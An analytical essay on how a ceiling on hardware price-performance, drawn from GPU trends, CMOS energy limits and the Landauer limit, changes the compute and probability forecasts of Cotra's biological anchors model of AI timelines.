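In 2022 Epoch AI estimated how fast GPUs could become with no new technology. It used data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 to fit a formula that predicts a GPU's speed from the size of its transistors and its number of cores, the small processors that work in parallel. Transistor size and core count together explained 95% of the variation in the logarithm of 32-bit speed. In the formula, a GPU with ten times as many cores is 8.3 times as fast, and halving the transistor size makes a GPU 32% faster.

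Epoch AI then extended both trends until they met a limit. Transistors will most likely stop shrinking somewhere between 0.7 and 3 nanometres. The lower figure is the width of a key part of the transistor, the fin, in a 2020 laboratory prototype, and isn't much larger than a silicon atom. Designers can still add cores after that by using fewer transistors per core, but only down to roughly the lowest number in past GPUs, which is 600,000 for all GPUs and over two million for those used in AI. In the median forecast, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and designers stop adding cores in 2033. Epoch AI expects the performance of top GPUs to level off between 2027 and 2035, at 1e14 to 1e15 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic.

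Epoch AI converts that plateau to between 1e22 and 1e23 FLOP per dollar, assuming constant prices and three years of use. The conversion appears to be wrong. Three years is 9.47e7 seconds, so a GPU running at 1e14 FLOP/s performs 9.5e21 FLOP in that time, and one running at 1e15 FLOP/s performs 9.5e22. Those totals match the published range, but they are one GPU's output over three years and must still be divided by its price to give FLOP per dollar.

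| Price of the card | FLOP per dollar at 1e14 FLOP/s | FLOP per dollar at 1e15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| $1 (reproduces the published range) | 9.5e21 | 9.5e22 |
| $1,000 | 9.5e18 | 9.5e19 |
| $10,000 | 9.5e17 | 9.5e18 |
| $26,000 (an H100 in 2025) | 3.6e17 | 3.6e18 |

Buyers might keep their GPUs for more than three years once miniaturisation ends, as a footnote to the estimate points out. Ten years of use instead of three would raise the figures only 3.3-fold. A $1,000 card running at 1e14 FLOP/s would need more than 3,000 years to deliver 1e22 FLOP per dollar.

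At $1,000 a card, ordinary GPUs would still fall short of Cotra's 1e24 by a factor of at least 10,000 in the mid-2030s. The uncorrected figure of 1e23 would put them within a factor of ten, a gap that even a modest new technology could close.

The plateau covers 32-bit arithmetic without tensor cores, so it needs one more adjustment before it can be compared with the starting value. An H100 already reaches 9.9e14 FLOP/s at 16 bits, the top of the unadjusted range. Nvidia's chips gained an order of magnitude from 16-bit support and tensor cores, and applying the same gain raises the plateau to between 1e15 and 1e16 FLOP/s. At a price of $26,000, with three years of use at 40% utilisation, that is 1.5e18 to 1.5e19 FLOP per dollar. The average chip sold at the end of 2025 is already above the bottom of that range.

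The plateau depends partly on how steeply past trends rose, which is another reason not to treat it as a hard limit. Epoch AI ran the same calculation for the median GPU and got a higher final speed, 3e14 to 5e15 FLOP/s, although physics must set the same limit for both. The median GPU's speed had been doubling every 2.3 years rather than 2.7, so its trend line climbed further before stopping. The model also leaves out stacked chips, designs with far fewer transistors per core than in the past, and every alternative to the GPU. Its result is best read as an estimate of how far shrinking transistors can take the present design.

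### From energy to price

A chip needs electricity even if it costs nothing to make. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6e6 joules, so at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour a dollar buys 20 kilowatt-hours, or 7.2e7 joules. That sets an upper limit on price-performance:

maximum FLOP per dollar = FLOP per joule × joules per dollar

The cost of the hardware comes on top. Since costs add up, the two parts combine as

1 / (FLOP per dollar) = 1 / (FLOP per dollar of hardware) + 1 / (FLOP per dollar of electricity)

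The logistic equation has the same structure. If the part of the price that never falls is the cost of electricity, used as efficiently as physics allows, the first formula gives the ceiling C directly.

Electricity still adds only about 10% to the price of a chip. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, put the H100's efficiency at about 1.4e12 16-bit FLOP per joule. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar of electricity buys 1.0e20 FLOP, about 70 times what a dollar spent on the chip buys.

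Energy efficiency has been improving almost as fast as price-performance, with FLOP per joule doubling every 2.7 years since 2000. While both trends continue, electricity's share of the cost grows only slowly. Once efficiency stops improving, every further fall in hardware prices raises that share.

### The limit for conventional chips

CMOS is the technology behind nearly all digital chips today. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient it could become by adding up the energy that each operation uses. Nearly all of it goes into switching transistors and charging the wires that connect them. Their model, with the same number of transistors and wires for simplicity, is

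energy per FLOP = N × (Q + c × L × V²)

- N is the number of transistors that switch, and of wires that charge, in each operation: 30 to 3,000.
- Q is the energy to switch one transistor: 3e-20 to 1e-18 joules.
- c is the capacitance of a metre of wire, meaning the charge it takes up per volt: 2e-11 to 2e-10 farads.
- L is the average length of each wire: 12.5 to 190 nanometres.
- V is the voltage: 0.1 to 0.6 volts.

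These ranges are for operations on 4-bit numbers, on the best chips that CMOS might ever allow. Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives N = 300, Q = 1.7e-19 joules, c = 6.3e-11 farads per metre, L = 49 nanometres and V = 0.24 volts. The wire term is then 1.9e-19 joules, about the same as Q. Adding Q and multiplying by 300 gives 1.1e-16 joules per operation, or 9.3e15 FLOP per joule.

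Ho and colleagues instead drew many random combinations from the ranges and got an average of 4.7e15. This average is lower because an unusually high value for either term raises the total by more than an unusually low value reduces it. They then divided by 16 to convert to 16 bits, since the size of a multiplication circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. The result is 2.9e14 FLOP per joule, 207 times the efficiency of the H100. If efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, chips would reach that level in about 2043.

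Most of the 207-fold gain has to come from the wires. Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts, and their wires are about 240 nanometres long, with a capacitance of 2e-10 farads per metre. Moving to the middle values above would cut the energy per wire by a factor of about 130. The lower voltage contributes a factor of eight, the shorter length a factor of five and the lower capacitance a factor of three.

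Each of those steps is hard. Capacitance per metre hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. The industry's roadmap projects that the spacing between transistors will shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, which corresponds to the longest wires in the range. With wires of that length and the other inputs at their middle values, the efficiency limit is 2.5 times lower. The uncertainty is therefore wide. In a summary of the paper, Ho and colleagues estimate that the remaining gain is between 50 and 1,000 times.

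Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note, puts today's chips at about 1e13 FLOP per joule. A 200-fold gain would raise that to 2e15, or 1.4e23 FLOP per dollar if electricity cost 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and the chips were free. This figure mixes number formats, because the 200-fold gain is measured from the H100 at 16 bits. The next table lists the formats separately.

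| Number format | FLOP per joule at the CMOS limit | FLOP per dollar at 5 cents per kWh | FLOP per dollar at 10 cents per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.9e14 | 2.1e22 | 1.1e22 |
| 8-bit | 1.2e15 | 8.5e22 | 4.2e22 |
| Round figure of 2e15 | 2.0e15 | 1.4e23 | 7.2e22 |
| 4-bit | 4.7e15 | 3.4e23 | 1.7e23 |

Every figure is below Cotra's 1e24, even assuming free chips and that all the electricity goes into computing. The starting value of 3.3e18 counts 16-bit operations, and the ceiling for those is 2.1e22, about a fiftieth of hers. Her curve starts from the cost of renting a chip, which includes electricity, so her ceiling has to include it too.

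At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, reaching 1e24 FLOP per dollar with conventional chips would take 1.4e16 FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues' estimate of the CMOS efficiency limit has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude. If the uncertainty is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the chance that CMOS can reach the required efficiency is about 1% at 16 bits and 25% at 4 bits. Someone who expects developers to train large models entirely in 4-bit arithmetic can't dismiss 1e24 on these grounds, though the chips would still have to cost almost nothing.

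Cheaper electricity would help, but it would have to be extremely cheap to reach 1e24 FLOP per dollar. At 2e15 FLOP per joule, 1e24 FLOP take 139 kilowatt-hours, so electricity would have to cost 0.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. At the 16-bit limit, it would have to cost 0.1 cents.

Energy also limits how much computation anyone can buy at that price. Ho and colleagues calculate that all the primary energy the world used in 2021, about 5e20 joules, would power a year-long training run of roughly 1e35 16-bit FLOP at the CMOS limit. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that much electricity would cost $7 trillion, and buying it would surely drive up the price of electricity.

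### The Landauer limit and beyond

A more basic limit comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat. At room temperature this minimum is 2.9e-21 joules, so one joule is enough for at most about 3e20 erasures.

To convert this limit to FLOP, Forethought counts the bits that each operation loses. An 8-bit multiplication takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it loses at least eight bits. Forethought assumes ten, to allow for intermediate steps. Dividing 3e20 bits per joule by ten bits per operation gives a limit of 3e19 FLOP per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude above the 1e13 that today's chips achieve. With electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the limit is 2.2e27 FLOP per dollar, about 2,000 times Cotra's ceiling.

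Real circuits are unlikely to get close to Forethought's limit. A multiplier is built from many small gates, most of which lose information, and heat would randomly flip a switch that holds only the minimum energy. Ho and colleagues think reliable switching takes 10 to 100 times that minimum. Their most favourable case for transistors assumes 30 switches of 3e-20 joules each and no energy lost in the wires. It gives 1.1e18 FLOP per joule at 4 bits and a quarter of that at 8 bits. The 8-bit figure is about a hundredth of Forethought's limit and corresponds to 2e25 FLOP per dollar.

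Reversible computing could in principle use less energy per operation than the Landauer limit, which applies only when a machine erases information. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of the other three input pairs. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs, so it has no bits to erase. The circuit can then return most of its electrical energy to the supply instead of losing it as heat.

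But a reversible computer has to move charge slowly to do so, and it has to store intermediate results until it can undo them. Each chip therefore does less work per second, so the price of the hardware matters more. Designers would also have to rebuild their circuits to keep signals in step, according to Ho and colleagues. One commenter on *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*, a 2021 article on the future of chips, ranked the readiness of reversible computing between that of self-replicating space probes and warp drive. Another called it a laboratory curiosity at very small scale.

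The CMOS estimate also excludes optical and analogue chips, so these could exceed it too, although so far they haven't matched ordinary chips. Physics World reports that an optical processor from Lightmatter performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light. That is 8.2e11 operations per joule, about 40% less than an H100.

The next table puts the estimates in one unit.

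| Basis of the estimate | Assumptions | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor model, adjusted to 16 bits | $26,000 per chip, three years, 40% utilisation | 1.5e18 to 1.5e19 |
| Cotra's 144-fold list | 2020 value of 1e17 or 9.5e17 | 1.4e19 or 1.4e20 |
| Energy limit of CMOS, 16-bit | Free chips, 5 cents per kWh | 2.1e22 |
| Cotra's ceiling | Includes unknown technologies | 1e24 |
| Landauer limit, 8-bit | Free chips, 5 cents per kWh | 2.2e27 |

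Whether computing power per dollar can rise from 1.4e20 to 2.1e22 depends mostly on manufacturing. No physical law prevents conventional chips from reaching the higher figure, but their price per operation would have to fall more than another hundredfold after all the improvements on Cotra's list. A ceiling of 1e24 in effect assumes a successor to CMOS. The Landauer limit is too remote to help a forecaster choose between 1e22 and 1e24, since it permits both.

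### Why the price could stall sooner

A smaller transistor lowers the price of computation only if it is cheaper to make. Constantin cites industry figures in which the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and has risen since. FLOP per dollar kept growing because designers used transistors more efficiently, for example with tensor cores and shorter number formats. If transistors keep getting more expensive, the factor of three that Cotra expected from them may improve speed without lowering the price of computation.

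The rising cost of factories is part of the reason. A reader with experience in the industry, commenting on *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, noted that the cost of a leading-edge factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. A factory that TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, opened in 2020 cost $17 billion, or 0.02% of world GDP. At those rates, a single factory would cost 1% of world GDP in 2047 and all of it by about 2079. If factory costs instead doubled every 5.5 years, a figure the same reader also cites, they would reach 1% in 2060.

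Another reader objected that each new factory also produces more, so the cost per chip can hold steady. This holds only if the market grows fast enough to absorb the output. Companies can't shrink a factory to a fiftieth of its full size, and smaller factories produce much less per dollar. Progress could therefore stop when chip sales can no longer pay for the next factory, well before transistors reach their smallest possible size.

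Stacking transistors in layers avoids the size limit but doesn't obviously reduce cost. Constantin expects three-dimensional designs to raise density at least tenfold by 2030, and the top of Veedrac's 20- to 100-fold range also depends on stacking. The industry reader notes that each extra layer needs its own passes through the machines, so a chip with twice as many layers takes about twice as much work. Each pass can also introduce defects. If every pass has a 1% chance of ruining the chip, 90% of chips survive ten passes, 37% survive 100 and 0.004% survive 1,000. Density then improves much more than transistors per dollar.

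Moving data may be a tighter constraint than arithmetic. In the figures that Ho and colleagues collect for modern chips, a 16-bit operation uses about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while reading one bit from main memory uses about 5 picojoules. Fetching a 16-bit number uses around 530 times as much energy as calculating with it, so the chip has to reuse each number hundreds of times to keep memory reads from using most of the energy. An H100 uses 0.7 picojoules per operation in total, so only about a fifth of its energy goes into the arithmetic.

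Manufacturers can make memory faster by stacking chips to widen the connection, but Constantin reports that the most advanced stacked memory cost $120 per gigabyte in 2023, compared with about $3 for ordinary memory. Constantin also reports that heat makes it difficult to stack more than 12 layers.

If programmers found no further ways to reuse data, usable FLOP per dollar would grow only as fast as memory bandwidth per dollar, which has doubled every nine years on Nvidia's data-centre chips. Usable FLOP per dollar would reach about 1.1e21 by 2100, whatever the limits on arithmetic. This is pessimistic, since programmers have kept finding ways to reuse data. Even so, the ceiling on peak FLOP can be much higher than the ceiling that matters for training. Analysts have begun to measure the difference. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index that compares chips for running AI models by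 speed, memory and communication between chips.

### Why the price could keep falling after chips stop improving

Computation could keep getting cheaper after chips stop getting faster. *Transformative AI and Compute* argues that hardware will first get better and then cheaper. Cotra's last three factors, which multiply to eight, describe this second stage, when competitors would also have time to catch up and push down profit margins. Applying the three factors raises the top of the adjusted transistor plateau from 1.5e19 to 1.2e20 FLOP per dollar.

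*Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*, an essay that its author presents as uncertain, argues that this stage will end when engineers have also used up the easy savings in the rest of the supply chain. After that, the real cost of useful computing would stay roughly constant.

Electricity reduces the benefit of cheaper chips. In an example from Ho and colleagues, an H100 costs $30,000 and uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years, for a total of $33,000. If the chip's price fell eightfold to $3,750, the total would fall to $6,750, making computation only 4.9 times cheaper. Keeping the chip for ten years instead of five would spread the $3,750 over twice as much work, but each year of work would still need $600 of electricity.

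## How the ceiling changes a compute forecast

Lowering the ceiling from 1e24 to 1e22 FLOP per dollar hardly changes how much training computation a developer could afford in 2050, but it cuts the amount for 2100 by a factor of 100. How much that matters depends on how much computation a transformative model needs, how much anyone will spend on it and how quickly training methods improve.

### Four ceilings compared

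The next table changes only the ceiling and keeps Cotra's other 2020 inputs, a start of 4e17 FLOP per dollar in 2025 and a doubling time of 2.5 years. The lowest ceiling, 1e20 FLOP per dollar, is close to what her list of known improvements could reach. A ceiling of 1e22 is about half the energy limit for conventional 16-bit chips, and 1e24 is the ceiling Cotra used.

| Year | Ceiling 1e20 | Ceiling 1e21 | Ceiling 1e22 | Ceiling 1e24 |
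|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1.6e18 | 1.6e18 | 1.6e18 | 1.6e18 |
| 2040 | 2.0e19 | 2.5e19 | 2.6e19 | 2.6e19 |
| 2050 | 8.0e19 | 2.9e20 | 3.9e20 | 4.1e20 |
| 2060 | 9.9e19 | 8.7e20 | 4.0e21 | 6.5e21 |
| 2075 | 1.0e20 | 1.0e21 | 9.8e21 | 3.0e23 |
| 2100 | 1.0e20 | 1.0e21 | 1.0e22 | 1.0e24 |

The 2050 entry for the 1e21 ceiling can be checked by hand. The ceiling is 2,500 times the starting value, and subtracting 1 gives 2,499. After ten doubling times, that is divided by 1,024, which leaves 2.44. Adding 1 back gives 3.44, and 1e21 / 3.44 is 2.9e20.

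In 2050 the top three ceilings give results within a factor of 1.4 of each other. The 1e20 ceiling, ten thousand times lower than Cotra's, reduces the result by only a factor of five. By 2100 all four curves have levelled off, so a ceiling ten times lower gives ten times less compute.

The real starting value was higher than Cotra's, so these differences appear several years earlier. Starting from 3.3e18 at the end of 2025, a curve with a ceiling of 1e20 reaches its midpoint in 2038 instead of 2045. By the end of 2050, a ceiling of 1e20 lowers the forecast by a factor of 35 compared with a ceiling of 1e24. A ceiling of 1e21 lowers it by a factor of 4.4, and one of 1e22 by a factor of 1.3.

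### What a developer could buy

Affordable compute also depends on the budget. *Planned summary for the Alignment Newsletter* summarises Cotra's report and explains how she set her spending limit. Projects such as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme suggest that a government could spend about 0.75% of GDP a year for around four years. Cotra raised this to 1% a year for five years because transformative AI would be worth more, which gives the whole project, including experiments and staff, 5% of one year's GDP. If the project costs five times as much as its final training run, the run can cost up to 1% of one year's GDP.

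US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020. If it grows 3% a year, 1% of GDP will be about $500 billion in 2050 and $2 trillion in 2100. Spending that starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years would reach this 1% limit in 2042. The table multiplies FLOP per dollar by the resulting budgets, which are in 2020 dollars and rounded to one significant figure.

| Year | Budget | Ceiling 1e20 | Ceiling 1e21 | Ceiling 1e22 | Ceiling 1e24 |
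|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | $6 billion | 9.5e27 | 9.6e27 | 9.6e27 | 9.6e27 |
| 2040 | $200 billion | 4.1e30 | 5.0e30 | 5.1e30 | 5.1e30 |
| 2050 | $500 billion | 4.0e31 | 1.5e32 | 2.0e32 | 2.0e32 |
| 2060 | $700 billion | 6.9e31 | 6.1e32 | 2.8e33 | 4.6e33 |
| 2075 | $1 trillion | 1.0e32 | 1.0e33 | 9.8e33 | 3.0e35 |
| 2100 | $2 trillion | 2.0e32 | 2.0e33 | 2.0e34 | 2.0e36 |

Without algorithmic progress, a ceiling of 1e24 would make the medium-horizon anchor's median of 3e34 FLOP affordable well before 2100, but the long-horizon anchor's 1e37 would never become affordable. With a ceiling of 1e22, affordable compute would level off just short of the medium-horizon median.

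Better algorithms lower all of these requirements. In the version of Cotra's model that Hadshar used for the tournament comparison, the largest possible reduction ranges from a factor of 100 for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors to 100,000 for the evolution anchor. Dividing each reduced requirement by $2 trillion gives the FLOP per dollar needed to afford it in 2100.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Largest algorithmic gain | Remaining requirement (FLOP) | FLOP per dollar needed |
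|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 100 | 1e26 | 5e13 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1e32 | 100 | 1e30 | 5e17 |
| Genome | 1e33 | 1,000 | 1e30 | 5e17 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3e34 | 1,000 | 3e31 | 1.5e19 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1e37 | 10,000 | 1e33 | 5e20 |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 100,000 | 1e36 | 5e23 |

The average chip sold at the end of 2025 delivers 3.3e18 FLOP per dollar, which is already enough for the first three anchors if the algorithms and the money are available. The medium-horizon anchor needs about five times as many FLOP per dollar. A ceiling of 1e20 therefore puts four of the six medians within reach, and a ceiling of 1e21 adds the long-horizon one. Raising the ceiling further to 1e23 adds none. The evolution anchor needs 5e23, half of Cotra's ceiling, so a slightly more pessimistic view of hardware would put it out of reach for the century.

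### From requirements to probabilities

Medians alone give too sharp a picture, because each anchor covers a wide range of requirements. Cotra told AXRP that her estimate of the training requirement spans about 22 orders of magnitude. A simplified version of her model can show what the ceiling does to the probabilities. It makes four assumptions:

- Each anchor's requirement follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on its median, with a standard deviation of 3.5 orders of magnitude.
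- The anchors have Cotra's weights: 5% for lifetime, 20%, 30% and 15% for short, medium and long horizons, and 10% each for genome and evolution. The last 10% never becomes affordable.
- Algorithmic progress halves every requirement each three years, with gains levelling off at the limits in the table above.
- Budgets are the ones already given.

The probability that someone can afford a transformative model is then

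sum over anchors of weight × Φ((log10 of budget − log10 of requirement) / 3.5)

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. Take the medium-horizon anchor in 2050 with a ceiling of 1e24. The budget of 2.0e32 FLOP has a logarithm of 32.3. By then algorithms have removed 2.4 orders of magnitude from the requirement, leaving 32.1. The budget is ahead by 0.2, or 0.06 standard deviations, so Φ is 52.5% and the anchor contributes about 16 percentage points.

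The simplified model uses a single standard deviation of 3.5, chosen to match Cotra's published results, and it matches them closely. It gives probabilities of 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 79% by 2100, while Hadshar reports about 8%, 46% and 78% for the original. The median is 2052 in both. Cotra's distributions have different shapes, so the figures below could be off by a few percentage points.

| Year | Ceiling 1e20 | Ceiling 1e21 | Ceiling 1e22 | Ceiling 1e24 |
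|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 2040 | 27% | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| 2050 | 41% | 45% | 46% | 46% |
| 2075 | 50% | 58% | 66% | 75% |
| 2100 | 53% | 61% | 68% | 79% |
| Median year | 2075 | 2054 | 2052 | 2052 |

The ceiling makes no real difference until 2040. By 2100, a ceiling of 1e22 instead of 1e24 lowers the forecast probability by 11 percentage points, nearly all of them from the medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors. The drop is modest for a hundredfold cut in compute because the requirements span such a wide range that any one factor of 100 covers only a small part of it.

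The median year, by contrast, hardly moves until the ceiling drops to 1e20, when it jumps by more than two decades. With that ceiling, the probability in 2050 is 41%, not far below its value with the other ceilings, but affordable compute has almost stopped growing by then, so the probability takes another 25 years to reach 50%. *Planned summary for the Alignment Newsletter* gives 2040 to 2080 as Cotra's range of plausible medians, so a very low ceiling alone moves the forecast close to the late end of that range.

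### The ceiling against the doubling time

Slower doubling produces the opposite pattern. The next table shows the same calculation with the superforecasters' doubling time of 4.1 years. It keeps Cotra's starting value, so only the doubling time changes.

| Ceiling | 2050, doubling in 2.5 years | 2050, doubling in 4.1 years | 2100, doubling in 2.5 years | 2100, doubling in 4.1 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
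| 1e20 | 8.0e19 | 2.2e19 | 1.0e20 | 1.0e20 |
| 1e21 | 2.9e20 | 2.7e19 | 1.0e21 | 9.9e20 |
| 1e22 | 3.9e20 | 2.7e19 | 1.0e22 | 9.3e21 |
| 1e24 | 4.1e20 | 2.7e19 | 1.0e24 | 1.1e23 |

With the ceiling at 1e24, the longer doubling time cuts FLOP per dollar in 2050 by a factor of 15. Lowering the ceiling would cut the 2050 figure by as much only if the ceiling were about 2.9e19, nine times the average at the end of 2025. In 2100, the longer doubling time cuts FLOP per dollar by a factor of nine, while lowering the ceiling to 1e22 cuts it by a factor of 100.

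The doubling time also affects the 2050 probability more, while the ceiling affects the 2100 probability more. A 4.1-year doubling time lowers the 2050 probability from 46% to 37% but the 2100 probability only from 79% to 75%. A ceiling of 1e22 leaves the 2050 probability at 46% and lowers the 2100 probability from 79% to 68%.

The effects of a lower ceiling and a longer doubling time don't simply add together, because FLOP per dollar in any year depends mainly on whichever constraint is tighter. If the ceiling is 1e22, lengthening the doubling time to 4.1 years makes almost no difference in 2100. The ceiling also matters less when progress is slow. With a doubling time of 4.1 years, lowering the ceiling from 1e24 to 1e22 reduces FLOP per dollar in 2100 by a factor of 12, compared with a factor of 100 under the shorter doubling time.

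### What the tournament comparison tested

The tournament comparison put other forecasters' numbers into Cotra's model but left the ceiling alone. Hadshar replaced three kinds of input with the superforecasters' medians:

- Hardware prices, with the slower doubling time and a starting value that was itself too low.
- Spending, which starts at $35 million instead of $1 billion and doubles every 8.4 years instead of roughly every two.
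- Algorithmic progress, which halves the requirement every 1.6 years instead of every two to 3.5.

The probability that the compute is affordable by 2050 fell from about 46% to 20%, and the probability that it is affordable by 2100 fell from 78% to 60%. Hadshar also used the ends of the 90% interval around the superforecasters' medians as inputs. The most aggressive inputs gave 32% by 2050 and 71% by 2100, and the most conservative gave 7% and 31%.

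The simplified model also comes close to these results, giving 19% and 62% for the median inputs, even though its spread was chosen to fit Cotra's figures rather than the tournament's. It can therefore show roughly how much each change contributes.

| Inputs taken from the superforecasters | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 79% |
| Hardware prices only | 39% | 76% |
| Spending only | 22% | 68% |
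| Algorithmic progress only | 52% | 79% |
| All three | 19% | 62% |

Spending affects the forecast most, as Hadshar found. Faster algorithmic progress raises the forecast for 2050 but not for 2100, because by 2100 algorithmic progress has reached its limit at either the slower or the faster rate.

The ceiling of 1e24 FLOP per dollar has little effect on these forecasts. With the superforecasters' inputs, FLOP per dollar reaches only 18% of the ceiling by 2100, and removing the ceiling would raise the 2100 probability by less than one percentage point. Lowering the ceiling to 1e22 would cut that probability from 62% to 52%. The most conservative inputs include a doubling time of 7.5 years, which produces only ten doublings between 2025 and 2100 and brings FLOP per dollar to about 3.7e20, so even a ceiling of 1e22 would be irrelevant in that forecast.

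The superforecasters probably wouldn't accept any of these outputs. When asked directly, their median estimate was a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, which the survey defined as a year in which world GDP rises more than 15% above its previous peak. Cotra's model gives about 35% by that date with their inputs. Cotra defines the term differently, and the model only estimates whether someone can afford the compute, but a gap this large suggests that the superforecasters disagreed with much more than the model's assumptions about hardware prices.

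### An uncertain ceiling

Cotra used a probability distribution for the training requirement but a single number for everything else, which Matthew Barnett objected to in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*. The final probabilities leave out her uncertainty about prices, algorithms and spending, so the forecast looks more certain than it is. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, likewise called the model overconfident because its doubling times are fixed values rather than distributions that change over time.

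Barnett also thought the hardware forecast was too optimistic, and put the chance that its milestones would arrive late at about 80%. The first few years are evidence against his view, since FLOP per dollar at the end of 2025 was well above Cotra's original curve, but most of the milestones he had in mind are still decades away.

Uncertainty about hardware has a tiny effect on the probability of an early date, although one reader replied that added uncertainty should also make early dates more likely, since it widens both ends of the distribution. The simplified model gives probabilities of 31%, 28% and 24% by 2040 for doubling times of 2, 2.5 and 3.5 years. If the three doubling times are equally likely, the average is 28%, the same as for 2.5 years alone. Compute in 2040 differs by one order of magnitude between the fastest and slowest doubling times, which is small compared with the spread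 in the training requirement. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, a companion to Hadshar's comparison, also describes that requirement as a very important driver of the results.

Uncertainty about the ceiling is larger and affects only the later decades. The weights below are illustrative and allow for both an early stall and an unknown technology.

| Ceiling | Weight | Probability by 2050 | Probability by 2100 |
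|---|---|---|---|
| 1e20 | 10% | 41% | 53% |
| 1e21 | 20% | 45% | 61% |
| 1e22 | 30% | 46% | 68% |
| 1e24 | 30% | 46% | 79% |
| 1e26 | 10% | 46% | 85% |
| Weighted average | | 46% | 70% |

The 2050 result is the same as with a single ceiling of 1e24, but the 2100 result falls from 79% to 70%. It falls because most of the weight lies below Cotra's ceiling, and because raising the ceiling increases the result less than lowering it reduces it. Raising it a hundredfold to 1e26 adds six points, while lowering it a hundredfold removes 11. The increase is smaller because FLOP per dollar doesn't quite reach 1e26 by 2100 and most anchors are already affordable.

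The forecast should average the probabilities that the five ceilings give, not the ceilings themselves. The weighted average of the ceilings is 1.0e25, nearly all of it from the 10% weight on 1e26, and using it in the model gives 83%. The median ceiling, 1e22, gives 68%, which is much closer to the right answer, so a median is the better choice for a forecaster who wants to use a single ceiling.

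Later models have dealt with the objection directly. Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model adds the effect of AI on the pace of research. Its *Monte Carlo analysis*, which runs the model many times with inputs drawn at random from Davidson's distributions, gives an 89% chance of full economic automation before 2100.

### How much rests on hardware progress

According to Astral Codex Ten, a writer known as nostalgebraist made the broader criticism that Cotra's model depends mostly on the assumption that Moore's law will continue. On this view, if it does, compute eventually becomes cheap enough to meet almost any requirement, including rerunning evolution, so the biology adds little to the forecast.

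If FLOP per dollar stays at 4e17 from 2025 onwards, the simplified model gives a probability of 23% by 2050 and 32% by 2100. Hardware progress therefore accounts for half of the 2050 probability and well over half of the 2100 probability. Earlier progress adds more per tenfold gain. A 250-fold improvement, up to a ceiling of 1e20, raises the 2100 probability from 32% to 53%, and a further 10,000-fold improvement, up to 1e24, raises it to 79%.

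Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied that continued hardware progress is one background assumption among many, and that the model is useful because it calculates a date given that assumption. This is a fair defence of the forecast for 2050, which needs mostly foreseeable improvements. It is weaker for 2100, where about a third of the probability comes from the increase from 1e20 to 1e24, and most of that increase needs technology nobody has built.

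This matters for how the report's defenders recommend using it. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms of the method, including that nobody is likely to build transformative AI by brute-force training on very long tasks, and that the model leaves out obvious obstacles such as the difficulty of collecting suitable training data. He still found it useful for judging which dates would be surprising. He put the chance of transformative AI at at least 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100.

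The argument for 2060 is that developers will be able to afford extremely large training runs by then. This argument still holds with a ceiling of 1e22, which lowers affordable compute in that year from 4.6e33 to 2.8e33 FLOP. A ceiling of 1e20 would weaken it by lowering affordable compute to 6.9e31 FLOP.

The argument for 2100 depends much more on the ceiling. Karnofsky points out that in Cotra's projection, a project could by then afford as many computations as all animals in history have performed. With the largest algorithmic gain, matching that total takes 1e36 FLOP. A ceiling of 1e24 FLOP per dollar provides 2e36 FLOP, while a ceiling of 1e22 provides 2e34, a fiftieth of what is needed. Karnofsky's other reason for expecting transformative AI by 2100 is that 80 years is a long time to find better methods, which doesn't depend on hardware prices. But anyone who uses the model as an upper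 bound on the date is relying on the part of the hardware curve that Cotra trusted least.

### What the record since 2020 shows

Cotra's hardware price input has held up well so far, and her largest error was in algorithmic progress. In a 2026 review that drew on John Crox's report card, Alexander estimated that effective compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic gains) grew 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold.

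*Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 revision of Davidson's model, used Epoch AI's data and reached similar conclusions. Hardware had been getting 35% to 60% more cost-effective each year, a doubling time of 1.5 to 2.3 years, which is a little shorter than Cotra's. New figures for compute and algorithms moved the model's date for full economic automation from 2040 to late 2034. Assuming that AI systems could already do a few percent of AI research tasks lowered the training requirement from 1e36 to about 2e32 FLOP. Together, the two changes moved the date to around 2030.

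Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months. She lengthened this halving time to between two and 3.5 years, reasoning that researchers can optimise a narrow, well-defined task more easily than a general one. Alexander explains that later research instead showed slower progress on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and faster progress at the frontier.

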